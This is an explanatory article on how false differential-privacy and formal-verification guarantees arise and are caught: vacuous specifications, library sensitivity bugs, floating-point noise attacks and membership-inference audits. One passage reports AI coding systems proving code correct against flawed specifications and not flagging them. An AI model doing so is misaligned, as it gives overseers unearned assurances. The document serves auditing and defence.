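# Detecting false privacy and security guarantees in AI-written code and proofs

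## What a formal guarantee promises and where it can fail

A formal guarantee is a precise mathematical claim about a program or an algorithm. For example, a statistical office may guarantee that its published tables reveal little about any one respondent, and a software company may guarantee that no input can crash its file parser. These guarantees cover every person in the data or every possible input. Nobody can test all of those cases, so they need proofs, which people or a computer program can check. Language models now write such programs, and sometimes the claims and proofs as well, so people need a way to notice when a guarantee is wrong.

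The published cases mainly concern guarantees from differential privacy, which limits what a program's output reveals about individuals, and program verification, which covers how a program behaves on all its inputs.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease, then publishes it again after one more patient arrives. Anyone who knows about the new patient can subtract the first number from the second to learn whether that patient has the disease. Differential privacy (DP) limits this kind of leak. The program adds random noise to its answer, and the definition caps how much one person's data can change the probabilities of the possible outputs.

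Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, call two datasets neighbours if one of them contains exactly one person's record more than the other. In the form most widely used today, a randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

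Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameters ε and δ bound the privacy loss, and smaller values mean more privacy. When δ = 0, as in the original definition, and ε = 1, no outcome can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely with a given person's data as without it, or vice versa. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a more concrete interpretation. If a fair coin flip decides whether a record enters the data, someone who sees only the output can guess the result of the flip correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2.

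The δ is slack in the inequality, and for a dataset of n people it must be much smaller than 1/n for the definition to keep its meaning. A program that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0, yet it exposes nδ people on average. Dwork and colleagues discuss nearly the same program and reject the "lottery" philosophy behind it.

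Differential privacy (DP) only limits how much an observer's conclusions can depend on any one person's record. The observer can still learn about people in general. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, an observer who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at risk, whether or not her record was in the study.

How much noise a program needs depends on the sensitivity of the value it computes, that is, the most that one person's data can change it. A count has sensitivity 1, because one more person raises it by at most 1. So does a whole histogram, since each person falls into a single bin. A sum of salaries has a sensitivity as large as the largest salary the program allows. The usual recipe draws noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is

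h(y) = (1/2λ) · exp(−|y|/λ).

The curve peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and the scale λ sets its width. When one person joins or leaves, the true answer moves by at most the sensitivity s, so the curve of possible outputs shifts by at most s. Its height at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(s/λ). Setting λ = s/ε makes this bound e^ε, as the definition requires.

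A program that answers one question with privacy loss ε₁ and another with privacy loss ε₂ has a total loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This remains true when two hospitals with overlapping patients publish their answers separately. This property, called composition, lets programmers build large private programs out of small ones. It also means that the total loss has to be tracked, and the code that does this is called a privacy accountant.

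The hospital's count has sensitivity 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1 gives ε = 1. Suppose a coding error halves the scale to 0.5. The privacy loss is now 1/0.5 = 2, and the cap on the ratio of probabilities rises from 2.72 to 7.39. Ten such counts have a total loss of 20, but the privacy accountant records 10. The outputs still look normal. If the true count is 2,000, either program might return 2000.7, and the two densities are equal at a distance of 0.69 from the true count. The faulty program's answers even look a little more accurate, because their standard deviation is 0.7 instead of 1.4. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that tests language models on DP, uses the same halving to construct claims that a competent reader should reject.

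### Program verification

A verifier is a program that checks mechanically whether code meets its specification, the formal statement of what the code must do. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. Here is a short method in it that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
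}
```

The two "ensures" lines are postconditions, which state what must be true of the result. The first requires c to be at least as large as both inputs, and the second requires c to equal one of them. A specification can also contain preconditions, which the method's caller must meet.

Without running the method, the verifier derives a list of proof obligations from the code and the specification, and it must prove them all before it accepts the program. On the path where a ≥ b, the method returns a, so the verifier has to show that a ≥ a, that a ≥ b, and that a equals one of the inputs. The other path yields the same three obligations for b, under the assumption that a < b. All six are trivial, and together they prove that the method meets its specification for every pair of integers.

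Loops take more work. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, the programmer would add a loop invariant, for instance that c is the largest number seen so far. The verifier must then prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop ends (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Dafny also checks some properties that nobody wrote down, such as that the program never divides by zero or reads beyond the end of an array. When a proof obligation fails, the verifier reports where. According to *AxDafny* (2026), this makes Dafny a good setting for models that write and revise code. A failure does not show that the code is wrong, because the verifier may be unable to find a proof that exists.

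Acceptance by the verifier guarantees only what the specification states. Without the second postcondition of Max, a method that returns |a| + |b| would also pass. Dafny's introductory guide shows that if the only postcondition for an absolute-value method is that the result is at least 0, a method that always returns 0 satisfies it. A proof is vacuous if the verifier accepts it but it establishes nothing of substance about the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a specification that allows 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7.

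Most verifiers also let the user declare a statement true without proving it. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, from the manual of a verifier for Java, recommends these trusted assumptions for facts that are too hard for the automatic prover, and as placeholders that the user should return to later. For the Ada language, Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* reserves them for facts about the outside world that no analysis of the program could establish, such as the size of a number type on a given machine. If an assumption is false, whatever the verifier derives from it may be false too, and the verifier will still accept the program.

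### Seven places to look

People who verify software have long kept lists of what a proof takes on trust. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, divides these into three groups: formal models of system components such as the processor, components that have no formal model such as the operating system, and the tools that check the proofs. A guarantee also depends on the mathematics that precedes the code and the description that follows it. Including those, a guarantee can fail in seven places.

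The theorem can be wrong. Privacy proofs are intricate, and Wang and colleagues call the reasoning error-prone even for specialists. If the theorem is wrong, a programmer who faithfully implements the published method also implements the error.

A theorem can be correct but not apply to the algorithm because the algorithm doesn't meet its conditions. *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They're Hard to Find*, a post on the website of the US standards institute NIST, gives an example. Noise of scale 1/ε is enough for a count, which has sensitivity 1. If someone publishes twice the count without increasing the noise, the sensitivity is 2 and the theorem no longer guarantees the stated ε.

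A guarantee can also fail in the code. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes "privacy hazards" that arise when the mathematics is put into practice, and the halved scale above is an example. In verified software, the faults tend to be in code that the proof didn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs and programs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer then had another AI agent attack it. More than 105 million runs on odd inputs found no memory fault in the library's own code, but a 156-byte archive crashed the program through an archive parser that no proof covered.

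Code can be proved correct against a specification that is itself wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a case in AI coding agents' implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. One routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but not for the larger ones, and the verifier accepted it. Models do not reliably notice such errors as they write proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of Lean tasks in which trying to prove code against flawed specifications exposed only about half of the flaws. In most of the other cases, the systems proved their code correct against the flawed specification. The system built on Claude did this in 34 cases and the one built on GPT-5.4 in 33.

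Differential privacy also has a specification problem, because its guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Dwork and colleagues note that a program with privacy loss ε when neighbours differ by one added record can have a loss of up to 2ε when they differ by one replaced record. Two libraries that both report ε = 1 can therefore provide different levels of privacy.

Every proof about a running program also rests on a model of the machine. Laplace noise is defined over the real numbers, but a computer's floating-point format can represent only finitely many of them. NIST's post lists this mismatch among the causes of privacy failures, along with poor random-number generators and running times. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that secrets do not leak, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the conclusion holds only for channels visible in the hardware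 model, which do not include timing. The more serious fault found in the attack on the Lean compression library was also at this level. It was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and that every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct.

The checker is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) published a repair for a flaw in its kernel, the core that checks proofs, that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. The flaw had already surfaced publicly in an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that a researcher had produced with AI assistance, according to the developers' postmortem (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise found errors in a verifier's front end that let false postconditions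 through. Such faults look rarer than the others, and a second, independent checker catches many of them, but a proof could get past both checkers by exploiting the July flaw together with an unrelated bug in the second.

The last place a guarantee can fail is the sentence that reports the result. When NIST released its guidelines, it gave the example of a vendor who says that re-identifying anyone will be impossible. No DP theorem supports that claim, because the definition bounds a ratio of probabilities and does not rule out any outcome. Symbolic Software (2026), one party to a dispute over a cryptographic library, reports that the library's status file listed a module as verified although the build settings made the verifier accept its proof without checking it. The NIST post on privacy bugs wrongly states that the doubled count satisfies DP with ε/2, which would be stronger privacy than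 intended. The actual loss is 2ε.

Proofs are still useful despite these failures. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has had bugs, but *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces them to the specification and to parts that the proof assumes are correct. It also reports that CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

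### False guarantees and unearned ones

A guarantee is false if the program, as it runs, does not have the promised property. For example, the guarantee of ε = 1 for the count with halved noise is false. A guarantee is unearned if the evidence given for it does not establish it, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone deletes both postconditions from the Max method, runs the verifier, and announces that Dafny has verified that the method returns the maximum. The method does return the maximum, but the verifier did not check this and would also have accepted a method that always returns 0.

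Strictly speaking, every false guarantee is also unearned, since no evidence can establish a false claim, but an unearned guarantee may still be true. A reader can show that a guarantee is unearned by finding a gap in the evidence for it, but the gap does not prove that the program is faulty. Proving the guarantee false requires a counterexample, such as an input on which the program misbehaves or a pair of neighbouring datasets whose output probabilities are too far apart.

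In differential privacy (DP), a proof gives an upper bound on the privacy loss, and an experiment called a privacy audit gives a lower bound. The audit runs the program with and without certain records and measures how well the outputs reveal whether those records were included. Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier whose proof gave an upper bound of 4, and their audit gave a lower bound of 1.8. If the proof is sound and the code follows it, the true loss is between 1.8 and 4. Otherwise, it may be well above 4, and the audit result would not rule that out.

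In the halved-noise example, the claimed loss is 1 and the true loss is 2. An audit that finds a loss of at least 1.4 contradicts the claim, so there must be an error in the proof or the code. An audit that finds a loss of at least 0.8 is consistent with the claim, even though the claim is false. An experiment can therefore refute a privacy claim but never confirm it, because the definition covers all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs, and an audit tries only some. Even a refutation has some chance of being wrong. Steinke and colleagues use 95% confidence and note that no empirical method reaches 100%.

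Ordinary software tests are worse than audits at detecting privacy faults. A test compares one output with the expected one, but a privacy fault is in the distribution of outputs. NIST's post lists ten outputs each from the faulty and correct programs for the doubled count, whose true value is 2,000. The faulty outputs range from 1998.9 to 2002.7 and the correct ones from 1996.4 to 2003.6, and no single number in either list looks suspicious. Telling the programs apart would take hundreds or thousands of outputs, and the tester would have to know the right sensitivity beforehand.

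Tests of verified code can reveal a wrong specification only if they include an input on which the error matters. The FrodoKEM routine passed its tests for the smallest version of the scheme, and the error was found only when its output for the larger versions didn't match the published test values. If the code is correct but its proof doesn't support the claimed guarantee, tests can't reveal the problem. The Max method without postconditions passes every valid test because the code is correct, even though its specification doesn't require it to return the maximum.

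## Thirteen privacy violations in open-source differential privacy libraries

Many programs rely on open-source libraries for differential privacy (DP), so one error in a library can make many guarantees false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 privacy violations from an audit of 12 of these libraries. The audited libraries included IBM's diffprivlib, Meta's Opacus (which trains neural networks with DP) and SmartNoise (which Microsoft developed with the open-source project OpenDP).

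The audit did not examine who or what wrote the code, so it provides no evidence on whether language models make these errors more or less often than people. The errors it catalogues can occur in any DP program. The authors used AI tools to write documentation and tests for their own software and to navigate the audited code.

### Recording a run and replaying it

A DP program alternates between ordinary code and a few routines called primitives. The ordinary code computes something from the data, such as a count, and passes it to a primitive, which adds noise. More ordinary code then processes the noisy result and may prepare the input for the next primitive. According to Cebere and colleagues, most violations come from the ordinary code. They call their audit "grey-box" because it examines this code but not the internal workings of the primitives.

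The tool Re:cord-play checks two conditions. First, changing one person's data must change the input to each primitive by at most the declared sensitivity. Second, nothing else in the program may depend on the data, except through outputs that are already noisy. If both conditions hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the primitives and the privacy accountant are correct, the program provides the privacy it claims.

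The check runs the program twice, first on a dataset D and then on a neighbouring dataset D′. In the first run, the tool logs every call to a primitive, including the declared sensitivity, noise scale, input, output and state of the random-number generator. In the second run, whenever the program calls a primitive, the tool logs the new input but returns the output it logged in the first run instead of drawing new noise.

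*Privacy in theory, bugs in practice*, Erb and Fitzsimons's blog post about the audit, illustrates this with a program that publishes twice the record count but declares a sensitivity of 1. The doubled count in the NIST post has the same fault.

| Logged value | Run on D (three records) | Replay on D′ (four records) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the Laplace primitive | 6 | 8 |
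| Output | 6.8 | 6.8, copied from the first run |

The input changed by 2, more than the declared sensitivity of 1, so the declared value is wrong and the developer knows which call to check.

The copied output matters when a program has several steps. Suppose a program computes a noisy count and uses it to choose the number of bars in a histogram. This is legitimate because code can use a noisy output in any way without further privacy loss. If each run drew fresh noise, however, the two runs might choose different numbers of bars, and the tool could not tell this harmless difference from a leak. When both runs use the same output, any remaining difference comes from the data. The tool also restores the random-number generator after each call, since many programs make other random choices, such as which records to use in a training step.

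If the two runs call different primitives, or call them in a different order, private data has influenced the program's control flow. A developer must add an explicit equality check for any other value that should be the same in both runs, such as a loop limit. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that people can overlook some of these values.

The test data can be small, such as 200 random records with two columns. Erb and Fitzsimons add, remove or replace one record to make a neighbouring dataset. Some of the added records are duplicates, and others contain values outside the range of the existing data or close to the largest number the computer can store. They report that all the audits together took only a few days.

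### Sampling the primitives

Record and replay assumes that the primitives are correct, which is risky if a programmer has written a new one. An extension, Re:cord-play-sample, tests them statistically. It runs a primitive many times on each of its two logged inputs, 6 and 8 in the example, then trains a classifier to guess which input produced a given output.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. Let α be the share of outputs from 6 that it attributes to 8, and β the share of outputs from 8 that it attributes to 6. If the primitive satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, every classifier must obey

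1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

In the example, the noise has scale 1 and the program's claimed guarantee is ε = 1 and δ = 0. A classifier that guesses "8" whenever the output is at least 8 correctly classifies half of the outputs from 8, so 1 − β = 0.5. It misclassifies ½e^(−2), or 6.8%, of the outputs from 6. If the guarantee held, 1 − β would be at most 2.72 × 0.068 = 0.18, so the claim is false.

The tool varies the classifier's threshold to estimate the δ that the primitive needs at each ε. It converts these estimates into a privacy loss distribution, which describes how likely each amount of privacy loss is. Privacy accountants can combine such distributions across many steps, so the tool can mix sampled estimates for new primitives with exact formulas for trusted ones. The total applies only to the tested pair of datasets and the path the program took. It can also be too low, because a weak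 classifier may miss a real difference.

Sampling each primitive separately takes much less work than sampling the whole program. The Laplace primitive returns a single number, and Erb and Fitzsimons say a few thousand samples are enough to test it. A whole program may return thousands of numbers that depend on each other, and telling apart two distributions of such outputs can take an impractical number of runs.

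### What the audit found

In three libraries, the declared sensitivity was too low. SmartNoise has a routine that estimates how strongly columns of data vary together. It limits every value to a permitted range and stores the result in a new variable, but then computes the estimate from the original values. The noise would be enough for the limited values, but a single extreme record can change the estimate by any amount.

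In diffprivlib's linear regression, one sensitivity should be the square of the largest absolute value that a feature can take. But the code compares the lower bound with itself instead of with the upper bound. For an age between 0 and 100, it computes a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000, which calls for no noise.

The third library, Private-PGM, includes JAM, an algorithm that generates synthetic data. JAM chooses which statistics to measure by the difference between two error scores. Replacing one person's record can raise one score by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the sensitivity is 4, but the library's code used a smaller value. JAM's original research code had the correct value, and Cebere and colleagues think the error arose when the algorithm was moved to the library.

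Five libraries let private data influence code that should not depend on it. The logistic regression in diffprivlib takes its list of possible classes from the data. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis, the list shows whether that patient is in the dataset. Similarly, two algorithms in the dpmm library take the range of each column from its largest value. Having the user supply the classes or the range fixes these faults.

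Opacus computes the expected size of a training batch from the exact number of records and uses that size to scale the training updates. This is a violation because Opacus assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, which makes the number of records private. The number would be public if neighbours differed by one replaced record. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows. The maintainers had received a similar report more than two years earlier and had not fixed the problem.

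MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine uses the raw data to determine which primitives to call. It calls one of them only if some person has more or fewer than one entry, so anyone who sees which primitives ran learns whether such a person exists. Another decision depends on whether a column has fewer than 100 distinct values.

The fifth library, Synthcity, has two faults in PrivBayes, an algorithm that generates synthetic records. PrivBayes learns which columns help to predict which others. It scores each candidate set of "parent" columns by how much they reveal about a given column, then picks a set with the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random but favours high scores. This choice is private, but the code then looks up the exact score of the chosen set and discards the parents if the score is not above a threshold. If the score is close to the threshold, one person's record can decide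 whether the parents are kept.

The other fault in PrivBayes removes the noise altogether. The code sets the noise scale to

2(d − K) / (nε),

where d is the number of columns, n the number of records and K the number of parents. With 1,000 records, ten columns, ε = 1 and K = 2, the scale is 0.016. Nothing in the code prevents K from equalling d, in which case the scale is 0 and the program releases the true values.

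Budget miscounting occurs when each step adds the right amount of noise but the total privacy loss is calculated incorrectly. MOSTLY AI's engine can run two primitives on the same numeric column, one to estimate its range and one to find values that are common enough to keep. Each uses ε of the privacy budget, so the column's real privacy loss is 2ε, but the engine records only ε.

SmartNoise's accountant for database queries errs in the other direction. For k steps that each cost ε, a standard theorem gives a total that is often much smaller than kε. Its main term is

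ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

The code leaves out the logarithm. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this term should be about 5.3, but the code computes 1,414. The accountant therefore never uses this bound and uses looser ones instead. No guarantee was false, but the accountant reports more privacy loss than necessary, so users use up their privacy budget (the total loss they are willing to accept) too early. Cebere and colleagues found the error because their sampled estimate was far below the accountant's figure.

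Because this error is harmless, the headline count of 13 violations is doubtful. The published paper's results table marks 12 faults in eight libraries, including the SmartNoise accountant error. If MOSTLY AI's two data-dependent decisions count separately, the text describes 12 violations and one harmless bug. In the conference talk *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Fitzsimons (2026) more cautiously refers to 13 "bugs", though in 11 libraries. The true number of faults is probably higher, because the authors say they generally stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

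They also tested how ten implementations handle infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison with NaN is false, so a check that replaces values above a limit leaves NaN unchanged. The NaN can then spread to the published result and reveal that someone's record contained it. Seven of the ten implementations failed. Google's was the only library that handled these values correctly throughout.

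### Noise on a finite computer

None of the 13 findings concerns the arithmetic inside the primitives, but earlier researchers had exploited that arithmetic to defeat DP libraries completely. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that a finite computer cannot represent a sample from the continuous distribution that the proof for Laplace noise assumes. Programs use floating-point numbers instead, usually with 53 binary digits of precision. The gaps between these numbers widen as the numbers get larger, for example from 2⁻⁵³ between ½ and 1 to 2⁻⁵² between 1 and 2.

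*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed why this matters. To produce Laplace noise of scale λ, programs usually draw a random number U between 0 and 1, compute λ · ln(U), and choose a random sign. Most generators return only evenly spaced values of U, such as multiples of 2⁻⁵³. The logarithm distorts the spacing, so several values of U can produce the same noise value, while some floating-point numbers never occur as noise. Adding the true answer shifts the pattern of missing values.

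Suppose the true answer is 0 for one dataset and 1 for its neighbour, and the noise has scale 3. In Mironov's example, the output 1.5 + 2·2⁻⁵² can occur only if the true answer is 1, and 1.5 + 3·2⁻⁵² only if it is 0. For either output, one of the two probabilities in the definition of DP is zero and the other is positive, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality when δ = 0.

For noise scales up to 3, a single output revealed the input at least 35% of the time. Even at a scale of one million, where the nominal ε is 10⁻⁶, the probability was almost 40%. All four general-purpose DP systems available to Mironov were vulnerable. In one of them, PINQ, he reconstructed a database of 18,000 records using fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total nominal privacy loss below 10⁻⁶.

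Mironov also explained why two obvious repairs fail. The first rounds the noise to a coarse grid, such as multiples of 2⁻³², before adding it. If the true answers for two neighbouring datasets differ by half a grid step, they have no possible outputs in common. The second fills the holes so that the noise can be any floating-point number, but adding the noise to the true answer still leaks information. When a program adds noise to 1, every result is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but when it adds noise to 0, small results can fall between those multiples. Any result that does rules out 1 as the true answer.

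Several libraries nevertheless relied on smoother noise without rounding the result. OpenDP and SmartNoise Core used high-precision arithmetic to generate noise without holes, and diffprivlib combined random samples to make the noise harder to reverse-engineer. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) found that for a count with ε = 1, about 25% of outputs from all three libraries still distinguished a count of 0 from a count of 1. The attack exploits the effect Mironov had described ten years earlier, although they present it as a new class of attack.

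Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, limits the true answer to a range from −B to B, adds the noise, rounds the sum to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and limits the result to the same range. The possible outputs are then the same for every dataset. Mironov proved that the privacy loss exceeds the intended 1/λ by at most 2⁻⁴⁹·B/λ, which is negligible unless B is huge. Rounding changes the result by up to λ. diffprivlib now includes this mechanism.

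Haney and colleagues proposed a more accurate method, interval refining, and built it into the Tumult platform. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly keeps a random half. After each step, it computes which noisy answers the remaining interval could produce. Once all of them round to the same floating-point number, it returns that number. The result has the same distribution as an ideal noisy answer after rounding, so the proof over the real numbers applies.

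Google's library draws noise from a discrete distribution, whose values lie on a grid, and rounds to a fixed precision. This avoids the holes, but *Are We There Yet?* (2021) reports that the running time of such samplers, including Google's, depends on the size of the noise. Someone who can time the program therefore learns something about the noise, and so about the true answer. The same paper extends Mironov's attack to Gaussian noise from NumPy and PyTorch.

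The first formal analysis of these mechanisms in floating-point arithmetic, *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026), came only in November 2026. Susag and Hsu computed the exact probability of every output for true answers of 0 and 1. Their tool found a counterexample for ordinary Laplace noise and verified the snapping mechanism in all nine settings they tried. In one setting, the verified bound was 1.06 for a nominal ε of 1. They used 16-bit numbers, for which the usual generator has only 2,048 possible values instead of 2⁵³, but they expect the results to carry over to larger formats.

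Finite arithmetic can also make the sensitivity wrong. If every value lies between 0 and 1, one more record should change a sum by at most 1. But a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and on many systems adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. Floating-point sums can change too much as well, because the computer rounds after every addition. In an example from Mironov, increasing one input by 1 increases the computed sum by 129. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that essentially all DP libraries had ignored such effects and added too little noise to sums. Their remedies include limiting the number of records and changing the order of summation.

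Even noise with the right distribution gives no protection if an attacker can predict and subtract it. Mironov noted that many standard random-number generators were unsuitable for differential privacy because they were predictable or had too little randomness. The generator in C#, the language of PINQ, returned only multiples of 1/(2³¹ − 1).

### Black-box tests and the doubled count

A black-box tester sees only a program's outputs, so the tester can't easily recognise the wrong amount of noise, as the doubled count in NIST's post showed. The post misstates that program's privacy loss as ε/2 instead of 2ε.

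The definition of DP confirms the larger figure, 2ε. Suppose ε = 1, so the noise has scale 1, and the doubled count is 2,000 for one dataset and 2,002 for its neighbour. The probability of an output of at most 2,000 is ½ for the first dataset and ½e^(−2), or 0.068, for the second. The ratio is e² ≈ 7.39, so the privacy loss is at least 2. A loss of ½ would allow a ratio of only 1.65. The post's rule that a sensitivity of s requires noise of scale s/ε also gives 2ε. The smaller figure may come from reasoning that the faulty program offers half as much privacy, but that would mean doubling the privacy loss, not halving it.

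A tester can estimate the noise scale by averaging the distances of a program's outputs from the true value. In the post's two lists of ten outputs, this average is 1.13 for the faulty program, whose scale is 1, and 1.61 for the correct program, whose scale is 2. With ten outputs and a scale of 2, the estimate has a standard error of 0.63, so 1.13 could easily come from a correct program. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the fault would be obvious to a tester who knows the true value and the right scale.

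Black-box testers for DP compare a program's outputs on two neighbouring datasets. *DP-Auditorium* (Ribero Díaz, 2024) describes a library of such testers from Google. One component proposes pairs of datasets that might reveal a violation. Another runs the program many times on both datasets in a pair and computes a lower bound on the program's true δ at the claimed ε. If this bound exceeds the claimed δ, the guarantee is almost certainly false; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

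The Google researchers tried the library on nine faulty mechanisms and five correct ones. No tester was best at everything, but on average the testers found most faults after fewer than ten proposed datasets. The researchers also examined a private training algorithm in TensorFlow that added s times the required noise, so its guarantee was false whenever s was below 1. Two of the four testers still detected the fault at s = 0.6, which is enough to catch the common mistake of halving the noise, but a smaller shortfall is harder to detect.

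### What each check misses

| Error | Record and replay | Record and replay with sampling | Black-box testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | Detects | Detects | Detects in simple programs |
| Data-dependent processing | Detects if calls differ or a developer marked the value | Same as record and replay | Detects if the outputs differ enough |
| Budget miscounting | Detects with a correct accountant | Detects | Detects if the excess is large |
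| Wrong theorem about a primitive | Misses | Can detect | Can detect |
| Floating-point holes in the noise | Misses | Probably misses | Probably misses |
| Predictable randomness | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Leaks through running time | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Even for entries marked "detects" in the table, the tester must try a pair of datasets that triggers the error. The test can also miss a fault that appears in one run out of 10,000. The same limitation applies to membership inference, which tests a trained model by guessing whose records were in its training data.

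Black-box testing needs no access to the code and makes no assumption about the cause of an error. It can therefore expose mistakes in published proofs, such as the faulty proofs for several versions of the sparse vector technique, a method for answering many queries. Record and replay would miss such a mistake if the code followed the faulty theorem. However, record and replay leads the developer to a particular call, while a black-box tester reports only that an error exists.

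The statistical tools are weak at detecting flaws in floating-point noise because they look for ranges of outputs that one dataset produces more often than the other. The holes in the noise's output are around 2⁻⁵² wide, and over any wider range the two distributions look as the proof predicts. Mironov's attack succeeds because it checks whether individual numbers are possible. Errors in sums are easier to find because record and replay measures the actual change in the computed sum, including rounding and overflow.

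None of the three methods can detect predictable randomness, because a predictable generator can still produce noise with the right distribution. Record and replay works best with an ordinary software generator, whose state it can save and restore. It can't audit code that draws its randomness from hardware, as OpenDP's core does, unless a developer substitutes a controllable source.

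## A private training method refuted by membership inference

Black-box testers can use membership inference to check a program that trains machine learning models. They examine the trained models and guess whose records were in the training data. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) applied this test to the open-source code for a published method of training neural networks. The method was supposed to guarantee a privacy loss of at most ε = 0.21, but they showed with 99.99999999% confidence that the code's privacy loss was above 2.79.

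### Private training with DP-SGD

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. For each training example, the program computes a gradient, a list of how the loss would change with each parameter. It averages the gradients over a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and detectably change the finished model.

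DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the standard way to prevent this. It first clips each example's gradient g, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C:

ĝ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

It then sums the clipped gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C. σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to this sensitivity.

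A privacy accountant then adds up the loss over thousands of such steps, and a better accountant can prove a much smaller total for the same program. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the original DP-SGD paper, gives an example with σ = 4 and batches that average 1% of the data. After 100 passes through the data, an older theorem gives ε = 9.34 and the paper's accountant gives 1.26. The accountant relies on the random choice of batches. A record is absent from about 99% of the steps, and an observer does not know which ones, so each step reveals less about it.

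The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Models trained without privacy exceed 99% accuracy. With ε near 1, the best private model was right 60% of the time, and accuracy above 80% required ε of about 8. At ε = 8, an outcome can be about 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

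### The claim and the attack

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed a variant that seemed to avoid much of this loss in accuracy. The gradient of each layer in a network is a product of the layer's input and an error signal from the next layer. The method clips the input to length C₁ and the error signal to length C₂, so the layer's gradient can't be longer than C₁C₂. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper reported 98.7% accuracy with ε = 0.07. The best earlier method had reached 98.1% with a larger ε.

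Tramèr and colleagues tested the settings that gave the most accurate MNIST model, for which the code reported 98.9% accuracy with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They mislabeled one test image and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Then they trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one.

A model that has trained on the altered image usually has a lower loss on it, so the attack guesses "present" when the loss is below 2.64 and "absent" otherwise. The attack tests the null hypothesis that the program meets its stated guarantee, and too many correct guesses refute it.

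Two error rates measure the attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record for which the attack guesses "present". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the record for which it makes the same guess. If the program satisfies differential privacy (DP), these rates obey the same inequality as the classifier in the library audit:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

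Solving for ε gives the audit formula:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is negligible. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 30, and its natural logarithm is 3.4, so the program's privacy loss ε is at least 3.4. If ε were 1, as claimed, the TPR could be at most 2.7% at that FPR.

This calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor only estimates them from a limited number of models. If a small experiment produces no false positives, the formula returns an infinite privacy loss. Auditors therefore compute Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with the observed counts, and put the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR into the formula. The table applies 95% intervals to the example.

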